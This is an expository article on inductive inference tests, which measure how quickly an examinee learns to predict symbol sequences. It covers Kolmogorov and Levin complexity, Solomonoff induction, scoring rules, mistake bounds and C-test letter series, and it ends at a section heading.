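# Inductive inference tests: measuring an agent by how quickly it learns to predict sequences

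## What an inductive inference test is

An inductive inference test measures how quickly an examinee (a person, an animal or a machine) learns the rule behind a sequence of symbols. The examiner reveals the sequence one symbol at a time, and the examinee guesses each symbol before it appears. Computer scientists took up the idea in the late 1990s as a way to measure intelligence in machines as well as people.

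Take a sequence that repeats the block 011 without end. The examiner shows the first symbol, 0, and a run might then go like this:

| Symbols seen so far | Guess | Next symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 01101 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 011011 | 0 | 0 | right |

If the examinee has found the block, every later guess will be right too. An examinee that always answers 1 gets four of these six guesses right, compared with three for the first examinee, but it will keep missing every third symbol. A plain count of correct guesses over a short run can therefore rank examinees in the wrong order.

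*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) gives the general form of the test. An examinee of any kind observes a non-random sequence of characters, usually bits, and has to start predicting the next one. It has learned to predict the sequence when, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. The predictions don't affect later characters. A person can answer by typing, an animal by pressing one of two levers for food, and a program by printing a bit.

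The test records only the examinee's predictions. However the examinee produces them, they match the output of some predictor, a rule or program that takes the symbols seen so far and gives either a guess at the next symbol or a probability for each possible one. The examinee need not be able to state the rule. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) separates prediction from induction in the narrow sense because a good prediction can come from averaging several rival models, while induction usually aims to find the single most plausible model and explain the data.

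The sequence needs a rule because a random one cannot separate good examinees from bad. If a fair coin decides each symbol, every predictor is right half the time on average. Out of 1,024 examinees, about one will get the first ten symbols right by luck, but that examinee will still average only five right out of the next ten.

IQ tests also contain sequence questions, such as "continue 2, 4, 6, 8", but the examinee sees all the terms at once and answers once. The result shows whether four terms were enough, but not whether two would have been enough or whether someone who failed would have found the rule after six. An examiner could get some of this information by setting many questions of different lengths, but only the step-by-step form measures the speed of learning directly, as the point in a single run where the errors stop.

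Feedback can also replace instructions, which matters when the examinee has no language. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe quote an earlier proposal for adapting a written series test to such examinees. The examiner would give the exercises one by one, and "after each guess, the subject must be given the correct ...", or else a reward or penalty.

### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Halmes points out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. The formula is 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), which is zero for the first four terms. Replacing the 2 in front of this product with another number can produce any fifth term, and all the resulting formulas still fit the first four. The reason to prefer 10 is that "double k" is simpler, so a theory of sequence prediction needs an exact definition of "simpler".

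The usual theory derives one from computer programs. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine carries out as instructions. In the standard model, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, the machine has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. Most programming languages are universal in this sense, and so is any real computer, apart from its limited memory. The reference machine is the universal machine that a theorist chooses for measuring the lengths of programs.

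The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A sequence of a million 1s (111111...) has a very low K. Its program needs the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, and an instruction to print 1 that many times. Doubling the length adds only about one bit. A sequence such as 010011000111..., where the runs of 0s and 1s grow by one symbol each time, has a slightly higher K because its program has to keep a counter.

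If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, so such programs can print fewer than one string in a thousand. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, draw the same contrast with decimal digits. "One thousand 9s in a row" describes a number completely, while "a random thousand-digit number" is just as short but fits a huge number of numbers, so it does not count as a description of any of them.

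A different reference machine gives different lengths, though for any two machines the gap never exceeds a fixed number of bits, whatever the sequence.

No program can compute K for every sequence. To know that a 300-bit program is the shortest one for x, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Running them all is not enough, because some keep running, and there is no general method for telling which of these will eventually stop (the halting problem). To prove by contradiction that K is uncomputable, suppose some program did compute it. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

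Anyone can search for short programs and keep the shortest one found so far. Such a search can approximate K only from above, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) notes in *Artificiality's First Exam*, and in general the searcher never learns how much shorter the shortest program might be.

### Levin complexity

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that also charges for running time. The Levin complexity of x is

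Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

where time(p) counts the computation steps that p takes to produce x. Suppose one program for x has 100 bits and needs about a million (2²⁰) steps, while a rival has 105 bits and needs 1,024 (2¹⁰). The 100-bit program wins on length alone. On Levin's measure it costs 120 against the rival's 115, and the rival wins.

Kt is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Every finite sequence has a program that lists its symbols, and that program's score is an upper bound on the sequence's Kt. This bound rules out any program that is too long or too slow to score below it, which leaves finitely many programs to run, each for a limited number of steps.

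Hernández-Orallo considers Kt's connection to search effort more important than its computability. Levin also described a universal search, which tries all programs in rotation with growing budgets of steps and gives shorter programs a larger share. The search reaches a program p after at most about 2^length(p) × time(p) steps. The base-2 logarithm of that product is length(p) + log₂ time(p), the quantity that Kt minimises. Kt therefore measures how much blind searching it takes to find the rule, and each extra bit doubles the search. The C-test, a set of letter series from 1998, rates the difficulty of its items by Kt.

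### The universal distribution and Solomonoff induction

Kolmogorov complexity ranks whole sequences by simplicity, but prediction requires probabilities. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) explain how to get them with a thought experiment in which the reference machine runs a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. It equals the sum of these program probabilities over all the programs that produce such an output, and short programs contribute by far the most to it.

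This weighting is the universal distribution. A common simplified version gives a finite sequence x, taken by itself, a weight of 2 to the power of −K(x), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A sequence whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, assigns probability M(xy)/M(x) to y coming after x. In effect, it averages the predictions of all programs consistent with the symbols seen so far, with weights that halve for every extra bit of program length.

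After six 1s, for example, the surviving programs include "print 1 for ever" and "print 1 six times, then 0 for ever". If these were the only programs, and their lengths were 10 and 16 bits, their weights would be in the ratio 64 to 1, and the next symbol would be 1 with probability 64/65, or about 98 per cent. The gap widens as more 1s appear, because a program that switches to 0 after n symbols has to contain the number n. This typically takes log₂ n bits or somewhat more, so the program's weight shrinks to roughly 1/n of its competitor's or less.

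Rathmanner and Hutter say the method reconciles two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. The method also works on sequences that are only partly predictable. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in its even-numbered places and random bits in its odd-numbered places. Solomonoff's formula approaches certainty on the digits of π and a probability of one half on the random bits, which is the best any predictor can do. Gács and Vitányi also report Solomonoff's theorem that the predictions converge in this way whenever some computable probability rule generates the sequence.

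M is uncomputable, like K, so no actual examinee can carry out Solomonoff induction. In the theory, it serves as an ideal for practical predictors to approximate.

### Prediction and compression

A string of coin tosses is hard to predict and hard to compress, for related reasons. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) states that, in general, a model that assigns probability p to an outcome lets us encode that outcome in roughly log(1/p) bits, and that we can read the code lengths of a valid code as probabilities.

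For sequences, the standard method is arithmetic coding. Sender and receiver each run a copy of the same predictor. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. The sender moves to the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part again for the second symbol, and so on. The width of the final interval equals the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the symbols that came, and the sender transmits just enough bits to single out a point inside it. From that point the receiver retraces the divisions and recovers the sequence. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out, the message comes to about

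Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

bits, so the quality of the predictions decides almost everything about the compression. A predictor that gives every symbol of a 100-bit sequence probability one half saves nothing, and the message is 100 bits long. One that gives probability 0.9 to each symbol that comes gets it down to about 15 bits.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that, for encoding schemes that meet certain conditions, as arithmetic coding does, near-optimal compression of a source is equivalent to accurate prediction of its next symbol, up to an additive constant.

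A compressor can do well without finding the shortest program. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which the length of a message depends on its probability under some source, from Kolmogorov's, which concerns the shortest program that produces an individual string, however long that program takes to run. The digits of π, for example, look statistically like coin tosses, so a compressor that relies on frequent symbols and repeated stretches can't shorten them, though a short program can print them all.

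*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this difference to argue that success at compressing ordinary data is compatible with Solomonoff-style induction but is only weak evidence for it, because any sufficiently general predictor will exploit regularities that are visible in the statistics. The objection is to inferring a particular way of finding rules from a low bit count, not to the arithmetic of coding. It is a good reason for test designers to include sequences whose rule cannot be detected from the symbol frequencies.

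### Origins

Psychologists used sequence questions long before anyone had a mathematical theory of them. Hernández-Orallo cites the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone's letter series (1937) as a forerunner of the computational tests.

The theory began separately, at the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Solomonoff circulated a manuscript there, *An Inductive Inference Machine*. According to Gács and Vitányi, John McCarthy held that every mathematical problem comes down to finding the input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its start as a counterexample. McCarthy replied that if one saw a machine produce that start and then carry on, the continuation would surely seem a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion stalled there, without a way to choose among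 the many machines that could have produced the same start.

Solomonoff proposed a preference for short programs in a 1960 report and a two-part 1964 paper. Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity a few years after the report. It now bears his name, though Solomonoff had already developed it as a by-product of his work on prediction. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, published in 1964, treats induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols and claims that all or almost all problems of induction fit this form. For example, predicting whether the next raven will be black means extending the sequence of past ravens. If that claim is right, sequence prediction is a much broader task than the puzzles in an IQ test suggest.

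E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language identification in the limit" describes a learner that receives information about an unknown language from a known class of languages, according to the abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. The learner guesses the language after each piece of information, and it succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes. It guesses a whole language rather than the next symbol, but the standard of success is similar to the one Halmes gives for sequences.

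The mathematician Gregory Chaitin briefly suggested in 1982 that this body of theory might help measure intelligence. Actual proposals came in the late 1990s and grew out of dissatisfaction with the Turing test. A machine passes that test if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. The philosopher John Searle had objected that passing would not prove understanding, because someone who knows no Chinese could hold a conversation in Chinese by looking up replies in a rule book.

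Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, answered by requiring that the machine also have a compressed representation of the subject matter, as Legg and Hutter (2007) summarise it in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. A giant table of replies is not compressed. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, say this requirement forces the test-taker to learn during the test. Halmes makes a related argument about sequence tests in general, that no look-up table can hold all the answers because there are infinitely many sequences. This argument works only if the test keeps using new items, since a machine's builder could copy any fixed, published list into a table.

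At almost the same time, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado independently developed a test without conversation. Their C-test of 1998 consists only of induction problems, in the form of computer-generated letter series. The difficulty of each series is calculated from the theory instead of from how many people fail it. The series look much like Thurstone's, and the examinee gets one guess at each.

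## How learning to predict is defined and scored

Unlike the C-test, a step-by-step test produces a long record of guesses for each sequence. The examiner has to decide from this record whether the examinee learned the sequence and how quickly. The standard definition of learning covers whether a sequence was learned but not how quickly, and it applies only to infinite sequences.

### Next-value success

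Write x₁x₂x₃... for an endless sequence and p(x₁...xₙ) for the symbol that a predictor p guesses after seeing the first n symbols. In the definition given by Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, p can learn to predict the sequence if there is a number m such that

p(x₁...xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

Under this criterion, called next-value success, every prediction after symbol m must be correct. m can differ from one sequence to another, and nobody has to be able to work it out. Legg credits the criterion to the Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš and traces it to Gold's work on identifying languages in the limit.

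The definition places no requirement on the first m predictions. Legg points out that a predictor that always guesses 0 can therefore learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. If the sequence starts with a million coin tosses, this predictor gets about half a million symbols wrong and gains no information about the tosses, but it still meets the definition because every later symbol is 0.

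### Naming the rule

In the sequence version of Gold's task, the learner outputs a program after each symbol and succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that generates the whole sequence. *Inductive Inference* (Angluin and Smith, 1983) surveys research on systems that infer general rules from examples in this way. Some researchers use looser standards, such as Blum and Blum, who let the final program be wrong in a finite number of places.

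Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks show in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* that a successful predictor always supplies a correct rule for the sequence. The rule is a program that outputs the symbols seen so far and then continues with whatever the predictor would guess. If the predictor makes no more mistakes, this program generates the sequence. A learner that names a new program of this kind after each mistake changes its hypothesis exactly as often as the predictor errs.

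A learner that has named a program can try to predict the next symbol by running the program until it prints one, but because of the halting problem, no general method can tell in advance whether it ever will. *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines* (Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle, 1994) uses a class of number sequences in which this matters. The first number in each sequence is the code number of a program that generates the whole sequence, so a learner can name the rule by repeating that number. But no predictor that gives an answer after every possible beginning can learn all the sequences in the class. Running the program with that code number works on these sequences, but on others it may never produce an answer.

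Case and colleagues compare naming the rule with predicting the sequence. If the predictor has to answer every time, naming the rule covers strictly more classes of sequences than prediction does. If the predictor may fail to answer a finite number of times, it can learn to predict some classes for which no learner can settle on a single program for each sequence.

In a test, the examinee has to answer every time, because the examiner sets a time limit and counts a missing answer as a mistake. Predictions are also easier to mark than rules. No general method can decide whether two programs generate the same sequence, so an examiner who asks for the rule may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar answer is right.

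### Why a finite test cannot confirm success

A finite run can't show whether a predictor meets the definition. Suppose one predictor repeats the last three symbols forever, and another does the same for 20,000 symbols and then always guesses 1. On the sequence 001001001... their records are identical for the first 20,000 symbols, but only the first predictor meets the definition. A predictor that gets the first 20,000 symbols wrong may also meet it, by getting every later symbol right.

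Freivalds and colleagues describe the same problem for a learner that has to stop and announce its final answer. By then it has seen only finitely many values, so it gives the same answer for two functions that differ only in later values. Such a learner can learn only very simple classes of functions.

An examiner who can read the examinee's program may be able to prove that the examinee will make no more mistakes. This is easy to prove for the predictor that repeats the last three symbols. When the examinee is a person or an animal, the examiner can judge only from the record of past predictions.

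The definition also does not account for speed. Changing any finite number of a predictor's guesses does not affect whether it succeeds. An examinee that finds the block 001 after six symbols succeeds, and so does one that needs six million, so the examiner needs another score to compare them.

### Total mistakes

The simplest score is the total number of mistakes in a run. For example, suppose two predictors are tested on the sequence 001001001... Predictor A always guesses 0. Predictor B guesses 1 for the first six symbols and then repeats what came three symbols earlier. A is wrong at every third symbol, while B is wrong only at symbols 1, 2, 4 and 5.

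| Symbols so far | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Mistakes by B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A has fewer mistakes than B up to symbol 11, the two tie from symbol 12 to symbol 14, and B has fewer from symbol 15 on. An examiner who stops after ten symbols will prefer A, which never learns the sequence. A leads early because 0 is twice as common as 1.

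A longer run corrects the ranking here, but a mistake count doesn't show when the mistakes happened. For example, a third predictor might err at symbols 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. After 10,000 symbols it has made four mistakes, the same number as B, but it will keep making them forever.

### The last mistake and runs of correct guesses

The position of the last mistake is closer to the definition, because it estimates m. B makes its last mistake at symbol 5, while A keeps making mistakes at symbols 3, 6, 9 and so on. B therefore leads on this score from symbol 6 onwards, much earlier than it does on total mistakes. But the score ranks the predictors correctly at symbol 6 only by luck, because B is still blindly guessing 1 and the symbol happens to be 1.

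A single late mistake can greatly raise this score. Someone who finds the block by symbol 6 but presses the wrong key at symbol 90 scores 90. Someone who guesses at random for 60 symbols before finding the block scores about 60 and appears to have learned faster.

Trials to criterion, a score familiar from animal experiments, is the number of symbols the examinee needs to reach a criterion chosen by the examiner, such as ten correct guesses in a row. Later errors don't affect the score. B guesses symbols 6 to 15 correctly, so it meets the criterion at symbol 15. A never gets more than two in a row, so it never meets the criterion.

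Random guessing can also meet the criterion, because a lucky streak can begin at many points in a long sequence. Someone who tosses a coin for each guess has about a 4 per cent chance of making ten correct guesses in a row at least once in 100 symbols, and about a 38 per cent chance in 1,000.

The examiner can reduce this risk with a longer criterion or a limit on the length of the run. Both can still fail if a wrong rule agrees with the right one for long stretches. On a sequence that repeats twenty 0s followed by a 1, predictor A gets ten predictions right in a row before it sees a 1. The criterion therefore has to be longer than any stretch an obvious wrong rule would get right.

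### Discounted reward

Scores can also count successes. In Halmes's version, the examinee gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the examiner adds up the rewards. Over an endless run the sum is infinite for both A and B, so it can't distinguish them. Halmes avoids this by assuming that either the examinee's life or the total available reward is finite.

Discounting is another way to keep the sum finite. The examiner picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward at symbol t by γ to the power t − 1. With γ = 0.9, a correct guess is worth 1 at the first symbol, 0.9 at the second and about 0.39 at the tenth, so examinees score more for being right early.

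The choice of γ can decide the ranking. In an endless run with γ = 0.9, A scores 7.0 and B scores 6.7. With γ = 0.95, A scores 13.7 and B scores 16.4. They tie when γ is about 0.91. With a low γ, long patterns also barely affect the score. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 symbols carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so an examinee that masters a block of 50 symbols gains almost nothing.

### Log loss

Unlike all these scores, log loss depends on how confident each guess was. It is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities the predictor gave to the symbols that occurred, and the same sum gives the length of a message in arithmetic coding. A symbol adds 1 bit if the predictor gave it a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.

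Suppose A and B both put a probability of 0.9 on each guess. After 30 symbols A has lost about 36 bits, even though two-thirds of its guesses were right. A predictor that gave both symbols a probability of one half throughout would have lost only 30 bits. A does worse because it is overconfident. If it gave 0 a probability of two-thirds, which is how often 0 comes up, it would lose about 27.5 bits. In general, a predictor minimises its expected log loss by reporting the true probabilities.

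Here are the two predictors on the first 30 symbols, by all the scores:

| Score after 30 symbols | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total mistakes | 10 | 4 |
| Position of last mistake | 30 | 5 |
| Symbols needed for ten correct in a row | not reached | 15 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.95 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Log loss at 90 per cent confidence (lower is better) | 36 bits | 17 bits |

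Under log loss, a predictor that gives a symbol probability zero incurs an infinite loss if that symbol comes, whatever else it has done. Log loss also penalizes excessive caution. A predictor that always gives the right symbol a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes, yet it loses about 97 bits over 100 symbols, almost as many as a coin-tosser.

People and animals usually give a guess without a probability. The examiner can assume the same confidence for every guess, as in the example above, but then log loss ranks examinees in the same order as total mistakes. For log loss to add information beyond the number of mistakes, the examiner has to collect probabilities, for instance by letting people place bets.

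### How few mistakes are enough

An examiner cannot tell from any of these scores whether four mistakes on a sequence is a good result. A simple prediction method with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes can serve as a standard for comparison.

Suppose the hidden rule belongs to a known list of deterministic rules, each of which fixes every symbol in the sequence. The predictor gives each rule a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Before each symbol appears, it adds up the weights of the remaining rules that predict each possible symbol, and guesses the symbol with the largest total. Once the symbol appears, it discards every rule that predicted a different one.

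When the vote is wrong, the rules that predicted wrong symbols held at least half of the remaining weight, and all of them are removed. After j mistakes, the remaining rules weigh at most 2⁻ʲ in total. The true rule is never wrong, so it stays on the list with its original weight. If that weight is 2⁻ᵏ, then 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻ʲ, so j ≤ k and the vote makes at most k mistakes. With 1,024 rules of equal weight, it makes at most ten.

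Bārzdiņš and Freivalds (1972), in *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, obtained a bound of this kind for infinite lists of rules. Freivalds and colleagues reproduce the proof. The rules are numbered, and rule n gets a weight slightly smaller than 1/n. The weights have to add up to 1, which rules out weights of exactly 1/n because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The vote then makes at most log₂ n mistakes on rule n, plus a much smaller term of order log₂ log₂ n.

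For the millionth rule on the list, this limit is about 30 mistakes. A predictor that follows the first listed rule that fits the symbols so far might go through nearly a million wrong rules before reaching the right one.

In general, no method can guarantee fewer mistakes than the vote does. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers 2ⁿ sequences of 0s and 1s, no two of which have the same first n symbols. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences has the opposite of the predicted symbol at each of the first n places, so the predictor makes n mistakes on it. A vote with equal weights makes at most n mistakes on any of the sequences.

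This is a worst case. Averaged over all 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n, every predictor gets half the symbols wrong. *Prediction of the next value of a function* (Podnieks, 1981) derives upper and lower bounds on the average number of mistakes for arbitrary finite sets of functions.

### The bound for log loss

A similar bound holds when the rules give probabilities instead of definite symbols. The predictor then uses a mixture, the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules assign to a sequence. If a rule has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the rule gives it. Taking logarithms,

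log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of the rule + log₂(1/w).

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) emphasise in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that this needs no assumption about where the sequence comes from. It holds even if an adversary chooses the symbols.

Hutter derives the limit on mistakes from this limit on log loss. A true deterministic rule of weight 2⁻ᵏ has no log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most k bits. Each time the mixture's best guess is wrong, it has given the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. It can therefore be wrong at most k times.

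Solomonoff induction gives a 100-bit program a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it makes at most about 100 mistakes when predicting the sequence that the program generates.

### Sequences with noise

If the sequence contains random symbols, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities keeps making mistakes. Next-value success is then impossible, and the position of the last mistake depends mostly on where the run ended. A useful score instead compares the agent with the predictor that knows the true probabilities.

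Solomonoff proved a bound for this case, which Hutter restates in a general form. At each step, take the difference between the true probability that the next symbol is 1 and the probability that the mixture gives it, and square it. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the expected sum of these squares over the whole endless run is at most

½ ln(1/w),

where w is the weight of the true probability rule. With Solomonoff's weights this is about 0.35 times the rule's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. For a 100-bit rule the sum is at most about 35. Since an error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, the mixture's probability can be off by that much at no more than about 3,500 symbols on average, however long the run.

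Hutter also bounds the extra mistakes. Let E be the number of mistakes expected from a predictor that knows the rule, and let S = ln(1/w). The mixture's expected number of mistakes is then at most

E + S + √(4ES + S²).

Suppose the rule has a complexity of 10 bits, so that S is about 7, and the informed predictor is expected to get 300 out of 900 symbols wrong. The mixture's expected number of errors is then at most about 398. Without noise, a 10-bit rule leads to no more than ten mistakes. Noise slows learning because a wrong guess no longer disproves a rule.

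A betting game in Hutter's paper illustrates how long the mixture can take to become profitable. A dealer uses a hidden deterministic rule to choose which of two dice to throw. One die has two black faces and four white, the other four black and two white. The player stakes $3 a round on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the dealer's rule earns 33 cents a round on average. Hutter's bound guarantees that the mixture has an expected profit after about 230 rounds for every bit of complexity in the rule, or about 2,300 rounds for a 10-bit rule.

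### What counts as fast

These bounds suggest judging an examinee's mistakes against k, the number of bits needed to pick out the rule. If a sequence repeats a block of 1,000 coin tosses, any examinee will get about 500 symbols wrong on average during the first pass, even though a short program can learn every repeating sequence. A fixed limit of 20 mistakes per sequence would therefore fail everyone on this one.

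For the sequence 001001001..., the list of rules can be all endlessly repeating blocks, with each block of length L given a weight of 2 to the power of −2L. The weights add up to 1, and the block 001 has a weight of 1/64, so the vote is guaranteed to make at most six mistakes. It actually makes at most two, because it may guess wrong at the first symbol, where there is a tie, and it errs at the third but never again. B's four mistakes are within the guarantee but more than the vote makes. A makes its seventh mistake at symbol 21, so by then the examiner can say that A is slower than the guarantee allows.

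The guarantee limits how many mistakes happen, but not when they happen. In a sequence of a thousand 0s followed by 1s forever, a sensible predictor will guess 0 at symbol 1,001 and be wrong. Because the design of the sequence causes this late mistake, an examiner who scores by the position of the last mistake can make a fair comparison by using the position of a good reference predictor's last mistake on the same sequence. A criterion of ten correct predictions in a row has the opposite problem, since an examinee can meet it 990 symbols before the change.

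Computing time is a further difficulty. *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* (Podnieks, 1977) proved that strategies achieving the log₂ n limit can need about 2 to the power of 2ᶜᵐ steps for the m-th prediction, where c is a constant. If c were 1, the fifth prediction would take about four billion steps, and the tenth would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Freivalds and colleagues state this as a worst case, and for simple families such as repeating blocks the vote takes little computation. For richer families, an examinee with a time limit may have to accept more mistakes to answer faster, and it would be unfair to mark it down for missing a limit that no physical device could reach in the time.

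The weights also matter. Legg proves that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so any practical yardstick has to give some rules more weight than others. An examinee may favour different rules because of what it already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor can beat the universal mixture by a wide margin on a sequence only if its program contains information about that sequence that the mixture lacked. For example, four mistakes on 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 would be a slow result for someone who knows the prime numbers but a fast one for a child who has never heard of them.

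## Building sequences with one defensible continuation and a known difficulty

In a step-by-step test, a guess counts as a mistake if it differs from the symbol the examiner's rule produces, even if the examinee had a rule behind it. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 can point to the formula Halmes gives for this continuation.

Showing more terms doesn't remove the problem. A fifth term of 10 rules out this formula, but 2k + (k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4)(k−5) gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then 132. A similar product can be added to fit an opening of any length. An examiner who wants to mark answers right or wrong therefore needs a reason to prefer one rule over the others that fit.

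### Goodman's version of the problem

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. A sequence rule can have the same form. For example, "double k up to the fourth term, and from the fifth term on double it and add 48" also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 58.

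Goodman argued that whether the green rule is simpler than the grue rule depends on the vocabulary. The green rule seems simpler to us because our definition of "grue" mentions a date. But people whose language started with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

Program length makes "simpler" exact, but it has the same weakness. A programming language could have a single instruction for "double k, and add 48 after the fourth term". The lengths of a sequence's shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the sequence. The choice of language is therefore almost irrelevant for a sequence of a million symbols, but it can matter a great deal for a test item with fewer than a dozen.

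Halmes presents the universal distribution as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. The justification is partly circular, because the distribution gives short programs more weight by definition. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that many philosophers of induction see no reason to choose one mechanism over another.

A test designer has an easier task than a scientist because the designer makes the sequences. The method therefore does not depend on nature being simple, and the designer can leave out any sequence for which simple rules give different continuations. For the C-test, a computer did this selection.

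### From programs to letter series

The C stands for comprehension, defined as finding the pattern behind the evidence. The series come from programs written in a very small language, modelled on a computer that has few instructions but can carry out any computation.

An even smaller toy language can illustrate the method. It has two variables, X and Y, which both start at the letter a. It has eight instructions of three bits each: print X, move X forward one letter, move X back one letter, the same three for Y, jump to the start of the program, and stop. The alphabet wraps around, so moving back from a gives z. The language is too weak to be a universal machine, but it can produce many typical letter series.

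For example, this program prints a, d, g, j, m and so on:

print X, X forward, X forward, X forward, jump

The program has five instructions, or 15 bits, and needs 21 steps to print the first five letters. The base-2 logarithm of 21 is about 4.4, so the Levin complexity of those five letters in the toy language is about 19.4.

A computer can find such ratings by enumeration: it runs every program up to a certain length for a limited number of steps and records what each one prints. To find all the series with a rating of at most h, it has to run each program of n bits for up to 2ʰ⁻ⁿ steps. There are 2ⁿ programs of that length, so each length takes up to 2ʰ steps. Across all lengths, this comes to about 230,000 steps for h = 14. For h = 60, a computer that runs a billion steps a second would need more than 2,000 years. Enumeration therefore works only for fairly easy series, and a 2026 successor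 to the C-test replaces it with a search guided by a language model.

Once the computer has a list of series for each difficulty, the examiner can sample from each list. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that the C-test has the same number of randomly chosen series at each difficulty. The total score is a sum over the difficulties.

### Three published items

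Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reproduce three items from the test:

| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The first series takes every third letter.

The second series interleaves two others. The letters in odd places (a, z, y, x) go back one letter at a time, and those in even places (a, c, e) go forward two at a time. The next letter is in an even place, so it is g. In the toy language, six instructions are enough: print X, X back, print Y, Y forward, Y forward, jump. The program has 18 bits and takes 21 steps to reach the g, which gives a rating of about 22.4. This is three more than the first series' rating, though both numbers depend on the language. The published ratings also differ by three, but the match is a coincidence.

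The third series is harder. One rule that fits the series splits it into the groups (c, a, b), (d, b, c, c) and (e, c, d, ...). Each group starts one letter later than the one before. Its last letter appears once in the first group, twice in the second and three times in the third, so the next letter is d.

These ratings measure the rule for the whole series, but an examinee can sometimes supply the one required letter without finding the whole rule. In the second item, anyone who notices the letters a, c, e in the even places can answer g without working out the letters in between. In the third, the examinee need only notice that another c followed b, c and guess by analogy that another d will follow c, d.

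*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) bases the difficulty of a task on the complexity of its solution rather than of the task itself, and treats the C-test as a case where the two complexities are the same. That is true if the solution is a program for the series, but less clear if it is a single letter.

### Patterns without exceptions

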